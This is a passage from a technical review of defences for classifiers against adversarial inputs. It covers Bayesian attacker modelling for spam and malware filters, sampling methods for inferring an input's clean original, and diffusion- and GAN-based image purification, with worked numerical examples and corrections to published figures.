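Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, also start from an attacker whose objective the defender doesn't know, but they look for an equilibrium. The number of possible classifiers grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. They prove that threshold classifiers with only a few parameters are enough to describe every equilibrium, which makes the problem manageable. This weakens the old objection that such games are too hard to solve. Adversarial risk analysis has more to offer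 on where the defender's probabilities for different kinds of attacker should come from, which this result doesn't settle.

### Simulating the spammer's choice

To find the probability that a spammer would turn x into x', Naveiro and colleagues imagine the spammer choosing among all the available changes, including no change. The spammer picks the one with the highest expected utility. The defender doesn't know the numbers behind this choice and gives each a distribution. In the main spam experiment these were:

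- **Gains and losses.** The spammer gains about 5 units if a message gets through and loses about 5 if the filter catches it. The defender is nearly certain of both figures, with a variance of only 0.01.
- **Costs.** Adding a word costs between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely.
- **Risk attitude.** The utility of a result is e^(ρ × (gain − cost)), with ρ between 0.4 and 0.6. This curve gets steeper as the result improves, so the spammer is willing to gamble for a large gain.
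- **Beliefs.** For each version of the message, the spammer has some idea of how likely the filter is to catch it. The defender represents this with a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1.

The computer draws one value from each distribution and solves the spammer's problem as if those values were true. Suppose it draws a gain and loss of 5, a cost of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.5 for a spammer with a (1,0) message. The spammer believes that the filter will catch the message 90% of the time if it is unchanged and 40% of the time if "meeting" is added. Leaving the message unchanged has an expected utility of 0.1 × 12.18 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 1.29. Adding the word gives 0.6 × 9.49 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 5.72, so this spammer adds it. In another draw, the spammer might think that the filter will catch the altered message 92% of the time. Adding the word then has an expected utility of only 0.82,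 so the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

The computer repeats this many times (1,000 in the timed experiments) and counts how often each choice is best. If "meeting" is the best choice in 700 of 1,000 draws, the attack probability is 0.7. With more draws, this fraction approaches the probability implied by the defender's distributions, but more draws can't correct those distributions if they are wrong.

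The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to model. They depend partly on what the spammer thinks the defender believes, and so on indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues centre them on the defender's own estimate of how likely the altered message is to be spam, which is a convenient way to end the regress.

The other ingredients matter less, and Gallego Alcalá omits them. That version of the model gives the spammer's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and assumes that making changes doesn't lower the utility. The spammer then chooses the version of the message that seems least likely to be caught, so the defender needs a distribution only for the spammer's beliefs. The simplification probably suits changes that take little effort, such as adding words, better than changes that could damage the message or the malware.

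A defender who has records of earlier attacks can count them instead. Banks and colleagues describe a standard formula that adds the observed counts to some starting counts. Suppose the defender starts with a count of 1 each for "add the word" and "leave it out", then learns of eight (1,0) spam messages, six of which had "meeting" added. The forecast probability that the spammer adds the word is (1 + 6)/(2 + 8), again 0.7. But the operator of a spam filter rarely sees both versions of a message, which is a good reason to model the spammer's decision instead.

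### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They recorded which of 54 words occurred in each email. For each of 100 random splits, they trained naive Bayes on three quarters of the emails and tested it on the rest. ACRA took the word probabilities and the share of spam from the same trained naive Bayes, so any difference between the two filters comes from the attacker model.

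The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each message. It knew how likely the filter was to catch each version, and its remaining values were the averages of the defender's distributions, so the defender's forecast was right on average. The experiment tests whether ACRA works when the forecast is good, which is a sensible first question but easier than the one a real defender faces.

The table gives the average results, as percentages, when both kinds of mistake count equally. The figures for naive Bayes without an attack come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

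| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6 | 6.8 (corrected) | 19 |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 76.1 | 6.8 (corrected) | 50 |
| ACRA, under attack | 91.9 | 1.9 | 17.7 |

Both papers give the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked as 0.680, which can't be right and is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. Spam makes up 39.4% of the emails, so missing half of it lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Blocking 68% of the legitimate mail would lower it by another 41 points, to 39%, but the reported accuracy is 76.1%. A rate of 0.068 would give 76.2%, and Naveiro and colleagues report a rate of 0.066 in a later experiment on the same emails.

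With the correction, ACRA's advantage is smaller than in the printed tables but still large. Under the same attack, it missed about a third as much spam as naive Bayes and blocked less than a third as much legitimate mail. The standard deviation of its accuracy across splits was 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for naive Bayes.

Naveiro and colleagues also varied how unsure the defender was about the spammer's beliefs. As this uncertainty grew, ACRA blocked more legitimate mail and missed more spam, though its accuracy stayed above 90%. In other runs, they raised the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to two, five and ten times the penalty for missing spam. ACRA then blocked less legitimate mail and missed more spam, as the threshold rule implies. A defender can change these penalties without retraining anything.

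Switching to a more accurate ordinary classifier wouldn't have solved the problem. In similar tests on the same collection, Gallego Alcalá found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 94.6% of clean emails correctly but only 66.3% under attack. Logistic regression fell from 92.8% to 68.1%. Naive Bayes was the least accurate of the four classifiers on clean emails, at 89.1%, but the most accurate under attack, at 77.4%. ACRA compensates for the attack but still relies on naive Bayes's rather crude model of emails. Its accuracy of 91.9% is below the random forest's 94.6% on clean emails.

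### Better than naive Bayes on unattacked mail

Surprisingly, ACRA was more accurate under attack (91.9%) than naive Bayes was without one (88.6%). Dalvi and colleagues had found a similar result in their game, where the adversary-aware filter stopped blocking legitimate messages.

Most of ACRA's improvement over naive Bayes comes from blocking fewer legitimate messages. Out of 1,000 emails with the same share of spam, naive Bayes without an attack would block about 41 legitimate messages and miss 75 spam messages, while ACRA under attack would block about 12 and miss 70.

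For example, suppose the two-word filter receives a message with "prize" but not "meeting". If it ignores attacks, it gives the message a 91% probability of being spam. But if spammers add "meeting" to 70% of such spam, only 30% still arrives without the word, and the probability drops to 75%. If they add it 95% of the time, the probability drops to 34%, and the filter lets the message through. In the experiment, spammers lost little by adding a word compared with what they could gain, so the model predicted that they would rarely leave a message unaltered.

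Naveiro and colleagues also mention a possible explanation from other researchers, that preparing for an adversary works like regularisation, a family of techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. That may well be true of adversarial training, but it doesn't explain this result well. ACRA didn't retrain naive Bayes, and a general improvement in fit wouldn't obviously show up almost entirely in one kind of mistake.

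The comparison also doesn't show that ACRA would beat naive Bayes if both received unaltered mail, because the 91.9% is for mail that spammers had altered and the 88.6% is for mail that they had not. In the example with the 95% forecast, a spammer who did nothing would get a "prize" message past the adversary-aware filter, whereas the ordinary filter would catch it. The extra accuracy comes from information about how spammers alter their mail, so it depends on them altering it that way.

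### Two added words

Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add up to two words and used two more email collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. To save time, ACRA examined a random sample half the size of the full set of possible originals. All figures are percentages.

| Emails | Filter under attack | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Naive Bayes | 72.4 | 6.6 | 60.1 |
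| UCI | ACRA | 90.4 | 3.7 | 18.7 |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53.4 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Enron-Spam | ACRA | 82.4 | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Ling-Spam | ACRA | 95.8 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

On the UCI emails, the second word hurt naive Bayes much more than it hurt ACRA. On the other two collections, naive Bayes missed every spam message. It still reached 80% accuracy on Ling-Spam because only about 17% of the test emails there were spam, as the three rates in each row imply. A filter that let every email through would have scored 83%.

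ACRA's result on Ling-Spam is excellent, but its result on Enron-Spam is much weaker. Judging by the rates, about 26% of the Enron-Spam emails were spam, so letting everything through would have been about 74% accurate, only eight points below ACRA. Few people would accept a filter that blocks 13% of their legitimate mail. Much of the weakness probably comes from naive Bayes. The attack doesn't alter legitimate mail, so it can't have caused naive Bayes to block 28% of it, and ACRA uses the same word probabilities. A better generative classifier might improve the result, and Naveiro and colleagues suggest trying one.

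These experiments are good evidence, from more than one collection of emails, that the rule can undo an attack the defender has forecast well. They are weaker evidence about current spam, because a list of a few dozen words is a very simple description of an email and spammers can do much more than add words.

### Other classifiers and more classes

ACRA needs a generative classifier because its sum uses p(x|malicious). Gallego and colleagues removed this restriction with the averaging rule given earlier, which runs the ordinary classifier on each possible original and weights the outputs by p(x|x'). The rule also allows any number of classes. Their malware example has three malicious classes (trojans, adware and viruses) and one harmless class. To simulate an attack on a file x, the computer draws a label from p(y|x). If the label is harmless, it leaves the file unchanged. Otherwise, it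 solves the attacker's problem for that type of malware.

The more general averaging rule gives a slightly different answer for the two-word filter. The weights are still 82% for the original (1,0) and 18% for (1,1). The ordinary classifier gives these originals a 91% and a 35% probability of being spam, so the average is 81%, compared with ACRA's 88%. The averaging rule allows a 9% chance that a (1,0) original was legitimate, even when the message arrives as (1,1). But if only spammers alter messages, any (1,0) message that became (1,1) must be spam. The averaging rule ignores this evidence from tampering, which ACRA takes into account.

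The averaging rule is exact if the attacker's change depends on the original but not on its label. Arce and colleagues make this assumption in their 2025 version of the theory, where the label depends only on the clean original and the model's parameters. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who alters images of every class just to cause mistakes. In spam and fraud, the label determines who tampers, so the defender should keep the label in the attacker model if the classifier allows it.

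Gallego and colleagues also consider defenders who know almost nothing about the attacker. Without modeling the attacker, such a defender could weight each possible original by its closeness to the received input, excluding the received input itself. For the (1,1) message, (1,0) and (0,1) are each one change away and get 40% each, while (0,0) is two changes away and gets 20%. The average probability of spam is 41%, so the filter lets the message through. This weighting treats an added "prize" as being as likely as an added "meeting", although no sensible spammer would add "prize". Gallego and colleagues say that explicit models of the attacker usually forecast better than such shortcuts. In this example, even a crude model would change the decision.

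All these versions require the defender to go through the possible originals. If the spammer can add at most one of 54 words, a received message has at most 55 possible originals. If the spammer can add or remove any of the words, there are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, and for an image the number is far larger.

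## Sampling possible originals when they cannot all be listed

The number of possible originals grows quickly as the attacker is allowed more changes. Naveiro and colleagues count up to 2ⁿ manipulations of a message described by n words. If the spammer can only add words, and at most k of them, they count on the order of nᵏ possible originals.

The exact number of possible originals depends on the message, because the spammer can only have added words that the message now contains. In the UCI experiments, a message with ten of the 54 words has 11 possible originals if the spammer adds at most one word and 56 if the spammer adds at most two. A message with all 54 words has 1,486 for at most two added words and about 3.5 million for at most five.

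Listing the possible originals takes less computation than using them. For each one, ACRA solves the spammer's decision problem K times (1,000 in the timed experiments). Each solution also takes longer when the spammer can add more words, because there are more options to compare. For the ten-word message, ACRA has to evaluate about 500,000 options if the spammer can add one word and about 60 million if the spammer can add two.

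### Simulating fewer attacks

Knowledge of the application can shorten the list, for example by ruling out words that a spammer couldn't plausibly add. For whatever remains, Naveiro and colleagues replace the full sum over originals with a sample. They use importance sampling, which concentrates the draws where they matter. Drawing from all spam would mostly produce messages that could never have become the received one, so they draw only from the possible originals, in proportion to how common each is in clean spam. With N draws, the sum is approximately

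(Q/N) × Σ p(x'|x, malicious), added up over the N sampled originals

where Q is the share of clean spam that the possible originals make up. In the two-word example, where spammers may add "meeting" but never "prize", a message with both words started as (1,1) or (1,0). These are 4% and 76% of spam, so Q is 0.8 and 95% of the draws are (1,0). The average attack probability is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.715, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.572, the same as the full sum. Q is itself a sum over the possible originals, but each term is only a product of word frequencies, which takes far less work than simulating a spammer.

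The filter can also stop sampling early. After each draw it updates the estimate of the sum and the estimate's standard deviation, and it blocks the message as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold by two standard deviations. This saves time only on blocked messages, because the filter always draws the full sample before letting a message through. The formula Naveiro and colleagues print gives the standard deviation of a single draw, not of the average, so the safety margin doesn't shrink as the sample grows and the rule is more cautious than it needs to be.

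They tested both measures on the UCI emails with a spammer who adds at most one word. The speed-up is the full method's running time divided by the sampled method's, and the other figures are percentages.

| Sample size, relative to the full list | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 91.9 | 1.9 | 17.7 | – | – |
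| 75% | 91.2 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 4.86 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 90.5 | 2.7 | 19.9 | 5.30 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 88.5 | 2.1 | 26.0 | 6.20 | 3.69 |
| 10% | 84.1 | 1.6 | 37.0 | not given | not given |

Sampling half as many originals lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and halved the typical running time. The mean speed-up is much higher than the median because the filter stops after a few draws on some messages. With the smallest samples, nearly all the extra mistakes were missed spam, as expected from a filter that requires a safety margin before it blocks a message. Even with a 10% sample, the filter was more accurate than undefended naive Bayes, which was 76.1% accurate under the same attack. But these lists of possible originals are short. For a message with 11 possible originals, a 10% sample is a single original, so the bottom row is weak evidence of how well a 10% sample of a million would work.

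The terms of the sum don't depend on one another, so several processors can compute them in parallel. On a 16-core processor, with a half-size sample and no early stopping, the filter ran almost five times as fast.

Naveiro and colleagues also suggest solving the spammer's problem fewer times per original. With few repetitions, some attacks never come up and would get a probability of zero, so they add one to the count of every option. With 50 repetitions and 46 options, an attack that never came up gets 1/96, or about 1%. This correction works badly when the options outnumber the repetitions. With 50 repetitions and 1,036 options, an attack that was the best choice every time would get only 51/1,086, or about 5%. They also suggest estimating the attack probabilities carefully for some pairs of original and received messages, then fitting a regression to predict the rest.

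### Keeping the simulations that match

These measures make ACRA faster, but it still needs a generative classifier and a manageable set of originals. The method that Gallego and colleagues set out in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) needs neither. The journal *Statistical Science* published the article in 2024. When x' arrives, the defence repeats four steps:

1. Draw a clean input x from p(x).
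2. Draw a label for it from the classifier's probabilities p(y|x).
3. Simulate the attacker once, with randomly drawn preferences and beliefs, to get an attacked input.
4. Keep x if the attacked input is identical to x', and otherwise throw it away.

This is a form of rejection sampling, and the originals it keeps are a sample from p(x|x'). To see why, consider a single run. It starts from a particular x with probability p(x), and the simulated attacker turns that x into x' with probability p(x'|x). The probability that a run starts from x and survives step 4 is therefore p(x) p(x'|x). Adding this up over every x gives the probability that a run survives at all, which is p(x'). Among the surviving runs, the share that started from x is

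p(x) p(x'|x) / p(x') = p(x|x')

by Bayes' rule.

Each run of this method solves the spammer's problem once, and unlikely attacks turn up less often across runs, so the method never has to calculate an attack probability. ACRA, by contrast, solves the problem 1,000 times to find out how likely one original was to become x'. The defender only has to be able to imitate the attacker. Stored training examples can supply the draws in step 1, and any classifier that outputs probabilities works for step 2.

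For the two-word filter, suppose the defence makes 10,000 runs in which spammers with a (1,0) message add "meeting" 70% of the time and change no other messages. On average, 2,588 runs end in (1,1). Of these, 2,128 started as (1,0) spam, 160 as spam that already had both words, and 300 as legitimate mail with both words. The original was (1,0) in 82% of the runs kept, which matches the direct calculation.

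The defence keeps about one run in four here. In general, it needs 1/p(x') runs on average for each original it keeps, so rare inputs need many runs. But steps 1 to 3 don't involve the received input, so a defender could run them in advance, store the results and look for matches when an input arrives.

### The discarded label

The 2020 procedure uses the label from step 2 only to simulate the attacker, then discards it and returns x. The defence classifies x' with the averaging rule, which is correct only if x' gives no further information about the label once the original is known, that is, if p(y|x, x') = p(y|x). The two-word filter breaks this condition because only spammers alter messages, so the rule went wrong there. Of the 2,588 surviving runs, 2,288 (88%) were spam, but averaging p(y|x) over the same runs gives 81%.

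The gap is larger for a message that arrives with "prize" but not "meeting". If spammers disguise 95% of such messages, the correct figure is 34%, but the averaging rule still gives the ordinary classifier's answer of 91%, because the message's only possible original is itself. The rule can't use the absence of a disguise as evidence, and that evidence is what let ACRA block fewer legitimate messages.

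Keeping the label from each run easily fixes this, at least when matches are exact. A run produces x, y and x' with probability p(x) p(y|x) p(x'|x, y), so the share of surviving runs with label y estimates p(y|x') without further assumptions. This estimate is noisier than the average because each run contributes a yes or no instead of a probability. With 100 surviving runs for the (1,1) message, its typical error is about three percentage points, compared with about two for the average. But the average converges to the wrong number, so more runs don't correct it.

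In practice, this matters more when the original leaves the label uncertain. A clean image of a 7 almost certainly has the label 7, and learning that somebody altered the image hardly changes that. An email reduced to a few dozen yes-or-no features leaves the label much less certain, so the discarded label can be valuable.

### When exact matches are too rare

With two words, exact matches are common. With 76 yes-or-no features there are about 7.6 × 10²² possible inputs, and most simulated attacks will never reproduce a given one. The usual answer in statistics is approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps simulations that come close enough. The defender chooses a summary s, a short description of an input, and a tolerance δ, and replaces step 4 with:

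keep x if the distance between s(attacked input) and s(x') is at most δ

Suppose the summary consists of 12 of the 76 features and the tolerance is one mismatch. There are 4,096 possible summaries, and 13 of them are within one mismatch of any given summary. If all summaries were equally common, about one run in 315 would survive. Real features are far from equally common or independent, so the true rate will vary by input, but the defence now has some surviving runs to use.

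However, the surviving originals are now a sample of those that lead to something resembling x', rather than a sample from p(x|x'). The quality of the answer depends on what the summary leaves out and how loose the tolerance is. If the defence accepts one mismatch in the two-word filter, messages with only "prize" or only "meeting" count as matches for a message with both. Out of 10,000 runs, 6,540 then survive instead of 2,588, and the share of spam among them falls from 88% to 50%. One mismatch in two features is a very loose tolerance, but a loose tolerance also mixes in originals that have little to do with the received input in larger problems, though the effect is milder.

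A tight tolerance, by contrast, accepts few runs, so the estimate becomes noisy unless the defender runs many more simulations. A good summary eases the trade-off between tight and loose tolerances by keeping only the features that separate the classes, but someone has to find those features for each application.

### The malware test

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* reports a test of this method on the malware data, which has 76 binary features and four classes. The attacker could change one feature. The defence used a 12-feature summary and a tolerance of 1.

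The classifier correctly classified 68% of the clean files and 52% of the attacked ones. With the attacker model, accuracy on attacked files rose to 66%, recovering 14 of the 16 points lost. A defence that averaged over nearby originals but treated them all as equally likely scored 52%, no better than no defence.

The second defender shows that smoothing a classifier's output by averaging over neighbours explains none of the recovery in this experiment. The gain came from knowing which neighbours an attacker was likely to have started from. Gallego Alcalá also describes treating everything within a set distance of x' as a possible original. This result suggests that such a set is of little use until the defender weights its members sensibly.

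The weights were very good here because the defender's beliefs were centred on the attacker's true values. Like the ACRA experiments, the test shows that the method works when the forecast is accurate. The test also didn't really require sampling. If an attacker can change at most one of 76 features, a received file has at most 77 possible originals, which a computer can list almost instantly. With up to four changes, the number is about 1.36 million, and the advantage of sampling would be much clearer.

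The defended classifier also stayed slightly below its accuracy on clean files, whereas ACRA ended up above naive Bayes's accuracy on clean data. The data and the classifiers differ, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the averaging rule may be part of the reason for the difference. The features leave a lot of doubt about a file's class, and a defence that kept the label from step 2 could have used the fact that harmless files are never altered.

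### Reweighting stored examples

Rejection sampling discards most of its simulations. Arce and colleagues avoid this by treating the stored training inputs x₁, …, x_N as the possible originals and weighting each one.

Their classifier is Bayesian, so instead of a single set of parameters it has a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, which represents the uncertainty that remains after training. In practice, the defender draws S sets of parameters θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior and combines their predictions. The attacker model becomes p(x'|x, θ), since an attacker with access to the system will choose different changes for different parameters.

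The simpler of their two defences, which they call offline, is

p(y|x') ≈ (1/S) Σₛ Σᵢ wₛᵢ p(y|xᵢ, θₛ)

wₛᵢ = p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ) / Σₖ p(x'|xₖ, θₛ)

For each parameter set, the weight wₛᵢ is the probability that the attacker would turn training input i into x', divided by the sum of these probabilities over all training inputs. The defence averages the classifier's outputs using these weights, then takes an unweighted average over the S parameter sets.

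The plain average rests on an assumption, that one received input gives negligible information about the parameters. The online defence drops it:

p(y|x') ≈ Σₛ Σᵢ p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ) p(y|xᵢ, θₛ) / Σₛ Σₖ p(x'|xₖ, θₛ)

Here a parameter set gets more weight if it makes the received input more likely. An invented example with two parameter sets and two stored images, A and B, shows the effect of this weighting. The last column is the weighted average of each row's label probabilities.

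| Parameter set | Attack probability, A and B | Probability that the label is 2, A and B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.78 |
| θ₂ | 0.001 and 0.009 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.17 |

The offline defence weights both parameter sets equally and arrives at 0.475, which is close to undecided. But the attack probabilities add up to 0.10 under θ₁ and only 0.01 under θ₂, so θ₁ explains the received image ten times better. The online defence therefore weights the two averages ten to one and arrives at 0.72. An attacked image is evidence about the parameters because the attacker used them to choose the change.

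Both defences avoid building a generative model of clean inputs, and neither needs a tolerance. Their serious drawbacks are that the defender has to keep the whole training set available after deployment and go through it for every prediction. With 60,000 stored images and ten parameter sets, that means computing 600,000 attack probabilities for one received image.

The defender also has to be able to calculate those probabilities, which Arce and colleagues regard as the more fundamental difficulty. Anyone can run a fifty-step gradient attack from a random starting point, but there is no formula for the probability that it produces a particular image. Reweighting needs such a formula, unlike rejection sampling. A defender can create one by assuming that the attacker follows a fixed procedure and then adds Gaussian noise to the result, though real attackers have no reason to add this noise.

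### Why images remain out of reach

Both approaches fail on images for related reasons. Suppose a defence uses rejection sampling on small digit images of 784 pixels, and accepts a simulated image only if every pixel is reasonably close to the received one. If each pixel passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 784 pass about once in 10³⁶ runs. This exaggerates the problem because pixels in real images are strongly related, but a photograph also has far more than 784 pixels. Comparing short summaries instead would raise the acceptance rate, but it is very hard to say which dozen numbers could safely summarise an image. The 2020 text itself treats the method as infeasible for images, and Arce and colleagues agree that approximate Bayesian computation scales poorly with the number of features.

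Reweighting can put almost all the weight on the nearest stored image, so the average over thousands of possible originals becomes a copy of that image. For example, suppose the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, and the attacked versions of two stored images lie at squared distances of 40 and 41 from x'. The first image gets about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight of the second, though they are almost equally far away. More noise spreads the weight over more images, but these start to include other digits. Both defences lost accuracy on clean digits in Arce and colleagues' experiments, and they attributed the loss to oversmoothing.

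The training set may well contain the true original of a spam message, because the same list of a few words can recur across messages. For a new photograph, it never contains the true original and at best has examples that resemble it.

Arce and colleagues consider neural methods promising here, in particular sequential neural posterior estimation, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. In general, such methods simulate many pairs of clean originals and attacked versions and train a network to infer the original from the attacked version, so that it outputs a distribution p(x|x') for any input. The network learns from every pair, including those that rejection sampling would discard, and doesn't need a tolerance. In the sequential version, the defender runs further simulations on the originals that already seem plausible for one particular x', which improves the answer for that input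 but must be repeated for each new one. A related technique trains the network to estimate p(x'|x) instead, which would supply the attack probabilities missing from the reweighting formulas.

This could make origin inference much faster once an input arrives. The task would still be hard, because a network that outputs a distribution over photographs has to solve most of the problem of generating photographs. The defender would also lose some flexibility, because the simulated pairs depend on the attacker model. If the defender's view of the attacker changed, they would have to run new simulations and retrain the network, though the classifier could stay the same.

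Gallego and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same difficulty in the abstract of their 2024 article, where they call the sampler an "initial procedure" and recommend moving the defence to the training stage when problems are large.

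## The case for cleaning inputs without a model of the attacker

Origin inference requires knowing how common each clean input is and how an attacker would change it. Defenders usually know much more about the first, because they can collect millions of clean photographs but can rarely predict how an unknown attacker will alter one. Supporters of purification argue that knowledge of clean data is enough. If attacked images differ measurably from clean ones, a program that has learned what clean images look like can move a received image back towards them, whatever the attack was, and pass the result to the classifier.

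The appeal is largely practical. A purifier learns from clean data alone, so a developer can put the same one in front of any classifier, including one already in use. The developer doesn't have to retrain either model when a new attack appears.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence in *PixelDefend* that attacked images differ measurably from clean ones. They trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and used it to assign each image a probability. Attacked images that people could barely tell from the originals typically got probabilities several orders of magnitude lower, although PixelCNN was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier. Random noise also lowered the probability but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. A low probability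 is therefore a sign that an image has been changed, but not that the change will harm classification.

Their purifier, PixelDefend, looks for the most probable image whose pixel values each differ from those of the received image by no more than a set amount. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image value by value and picks the most probable allowed value each time. Song and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later described an attack that reduced the accuracy of a normally trained classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%.

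The box has to be large enough to contain the clean original, but a box that is too large lets the purifier change the content. The two-word spam filter is an extreme case, because one word is half of the filter's input. Suppose a purifier replaces each message with the most common unaltered message that differs by at most one word. A message with both "prize" and "meeting" becomes one with only "prize", and the filter correctly blocks it. But a message with only "prize" becomes one with neither word, because 34.6% of unaltered mail contains neither and 33.4% contains only "prize", and the filter lets it through. An attack on a photograph usually changes each pixel only slightly, which helps explain why most work on purification deals with images.

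Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a different kind of generative model. In a generative adversarial network, a generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network tries to tell these images from real ones. Training continues until the generator's images are hard to recognise as artificial. The defence then looks for the z that minimises

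‖G(z) − x'‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of the received image x'. It runs gradient descent from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck. The generator has only learned to make clean-looking images, so it should have trouble reproducing the attack.

This works only if the generator can reproduce clean images well, which is easier for the digits and small clothing pictures used in the tests than for photographs. But a more flexible generator may reproduce the attack too. In a later comparison on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a search of this kind with a much stronger generator had a clean accuracy of 98% but a robust accuracy of only 11%.

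### Adding noise and removing it

That comparison comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, whose own method, DiffPure, reached 91% on the same task. It uses the denoiser of a diffusion model and works in three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values of the received image slightly and add random noise: √α × x' + √(1 − α) × noise. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises from 0 to 1.
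2. Run the learned denoiser backwards from t* to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to the ordinary classifier.

With α = 0.9 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, an attack with a budget of 8/255 shifts each value by at most 0.06, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise therefore hides the attack at any single pixel. The denoiser then fills in the details from what it has learned about clean images, and it has never learned to produce the attacker's pattern. But the attacker chooses the direction of every shift, so the pattern across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is harder to hide than the single-pixel comparison suggests.

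Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as more noise is added to them. At the highest noise level, both are pure noise. But the theorem doesn't show how alike they are at the low levels DiffPure uses, where some of the attack may survive.

Too much noise destroys the content. A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original. With high probability, the distance is at most

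‖attack‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) × C + γ × C′

where γ grows with the noise level, and C and C′ don't depend on it. The last two terms are the damage that the noise can do. The bound is too loose to help choose a noise level. For a CIFAR-10 image at α = 0.9, the second term alone is at least 26, while the attack has a size of only 3.5. The bound is also smallest with no noise at all, when DiffPure simply returns the attacked image.

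In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% under an attack designed for random purifiers. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call it a "purification error" when the noise is too high and the denoiser returns a convincing image of the wrong class.

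Nguyen and colleagues' own purifier uses more noise than DiffPure, then corrects the image during denoising so that it ends up in a ring around the input. The outer edge of the ring preserves the content, and the inner edge keeps the result from staying too close to a possibly attacked image. On ImageNet, the purifier reached 44.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They call this a record even against adversarial training, but the leading adversarially trained models score about 60% on that benchmark at the same budget. Their claim of greater speed is more convincing, as the purifier took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for a more elaborate version of DiffPure.

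### Attacks nobody foresaw

Nie and colleagues tested the main claim for purification by attacking the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier in three ways. One attack had an L∞ budget of 8/255, another had an L2 budget of 1, and the third bent the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Defence | Clean | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Bending attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
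| Adversarial training on L2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on bending attacks | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Each adversarially trained model did poorly against at least one attack it hadn't seen, while DiffPure did well against all three without having seen any of them. DiffPure's robust accuracies are probably too high, since a stronger attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reduced its robust accuracy to 47%. But the table still shows that adversarial training is weak against unseen attacks, and purification at least offers a way to address that.

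Purifiers still make some assumptions about the attack. DiffPure worked best with a noise level of 0.075 against L∞ attacks, 0.1 against L2 attacks and 0.15 against bending. Song and colleagues made their box somewhat larger than the attack they expected. In both cases, the defender needs a rough idea of how much the attacker will change the input, but doesn't need to know the attacker's goal or method.

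### One best guess at the original

These assumptions become clearer if purification is written as origin inference. Since p(x|x') is proportional to p(x'|x) p(x), the most probable original is the x that minimises −log p(x'|x) − log p(x). Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from this objective and write it as

‖x − x'‖² / (2σ²) + λ R(x)

The first term grows as x moves away from the received image, the second as x becomes less plausible as a clean image, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is 1 and R(x) is −log p(x), the x that minimizes the sum is the most probable original, assuming the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

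For example, suppose a pixel arrives with a value of 0.70, and such pixels in clean images of this kind average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If σ is 0.05, the best guess at the original value is 0.66. If σ is 0.2, the best guess is 0.54. The larger σ means the defender expects a larger change, so the closeness term is a very simple model of the attacker.

The same is true of the earlier purifiers. PixelDefend in effect assumes that every change inside its box is equally likely and that larger changes never happen. Defense-GAN treats all images its generator can produce as equally plausible and picks the one nearest to the input. DiffPure differs slightly by returning a random image instead of the most probable one. With a perfect denoiser, this image would be one draw from the possible originals, weighted as if the attack were part of the added noise.

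Keeping only one guess, as Arce and colleagues note that most purifiers do, can change the answer. Suppose a received image has three possible originals:

| Possible original | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | A |
| Second | 0.35 | B |
| Third | 0.25 | B |

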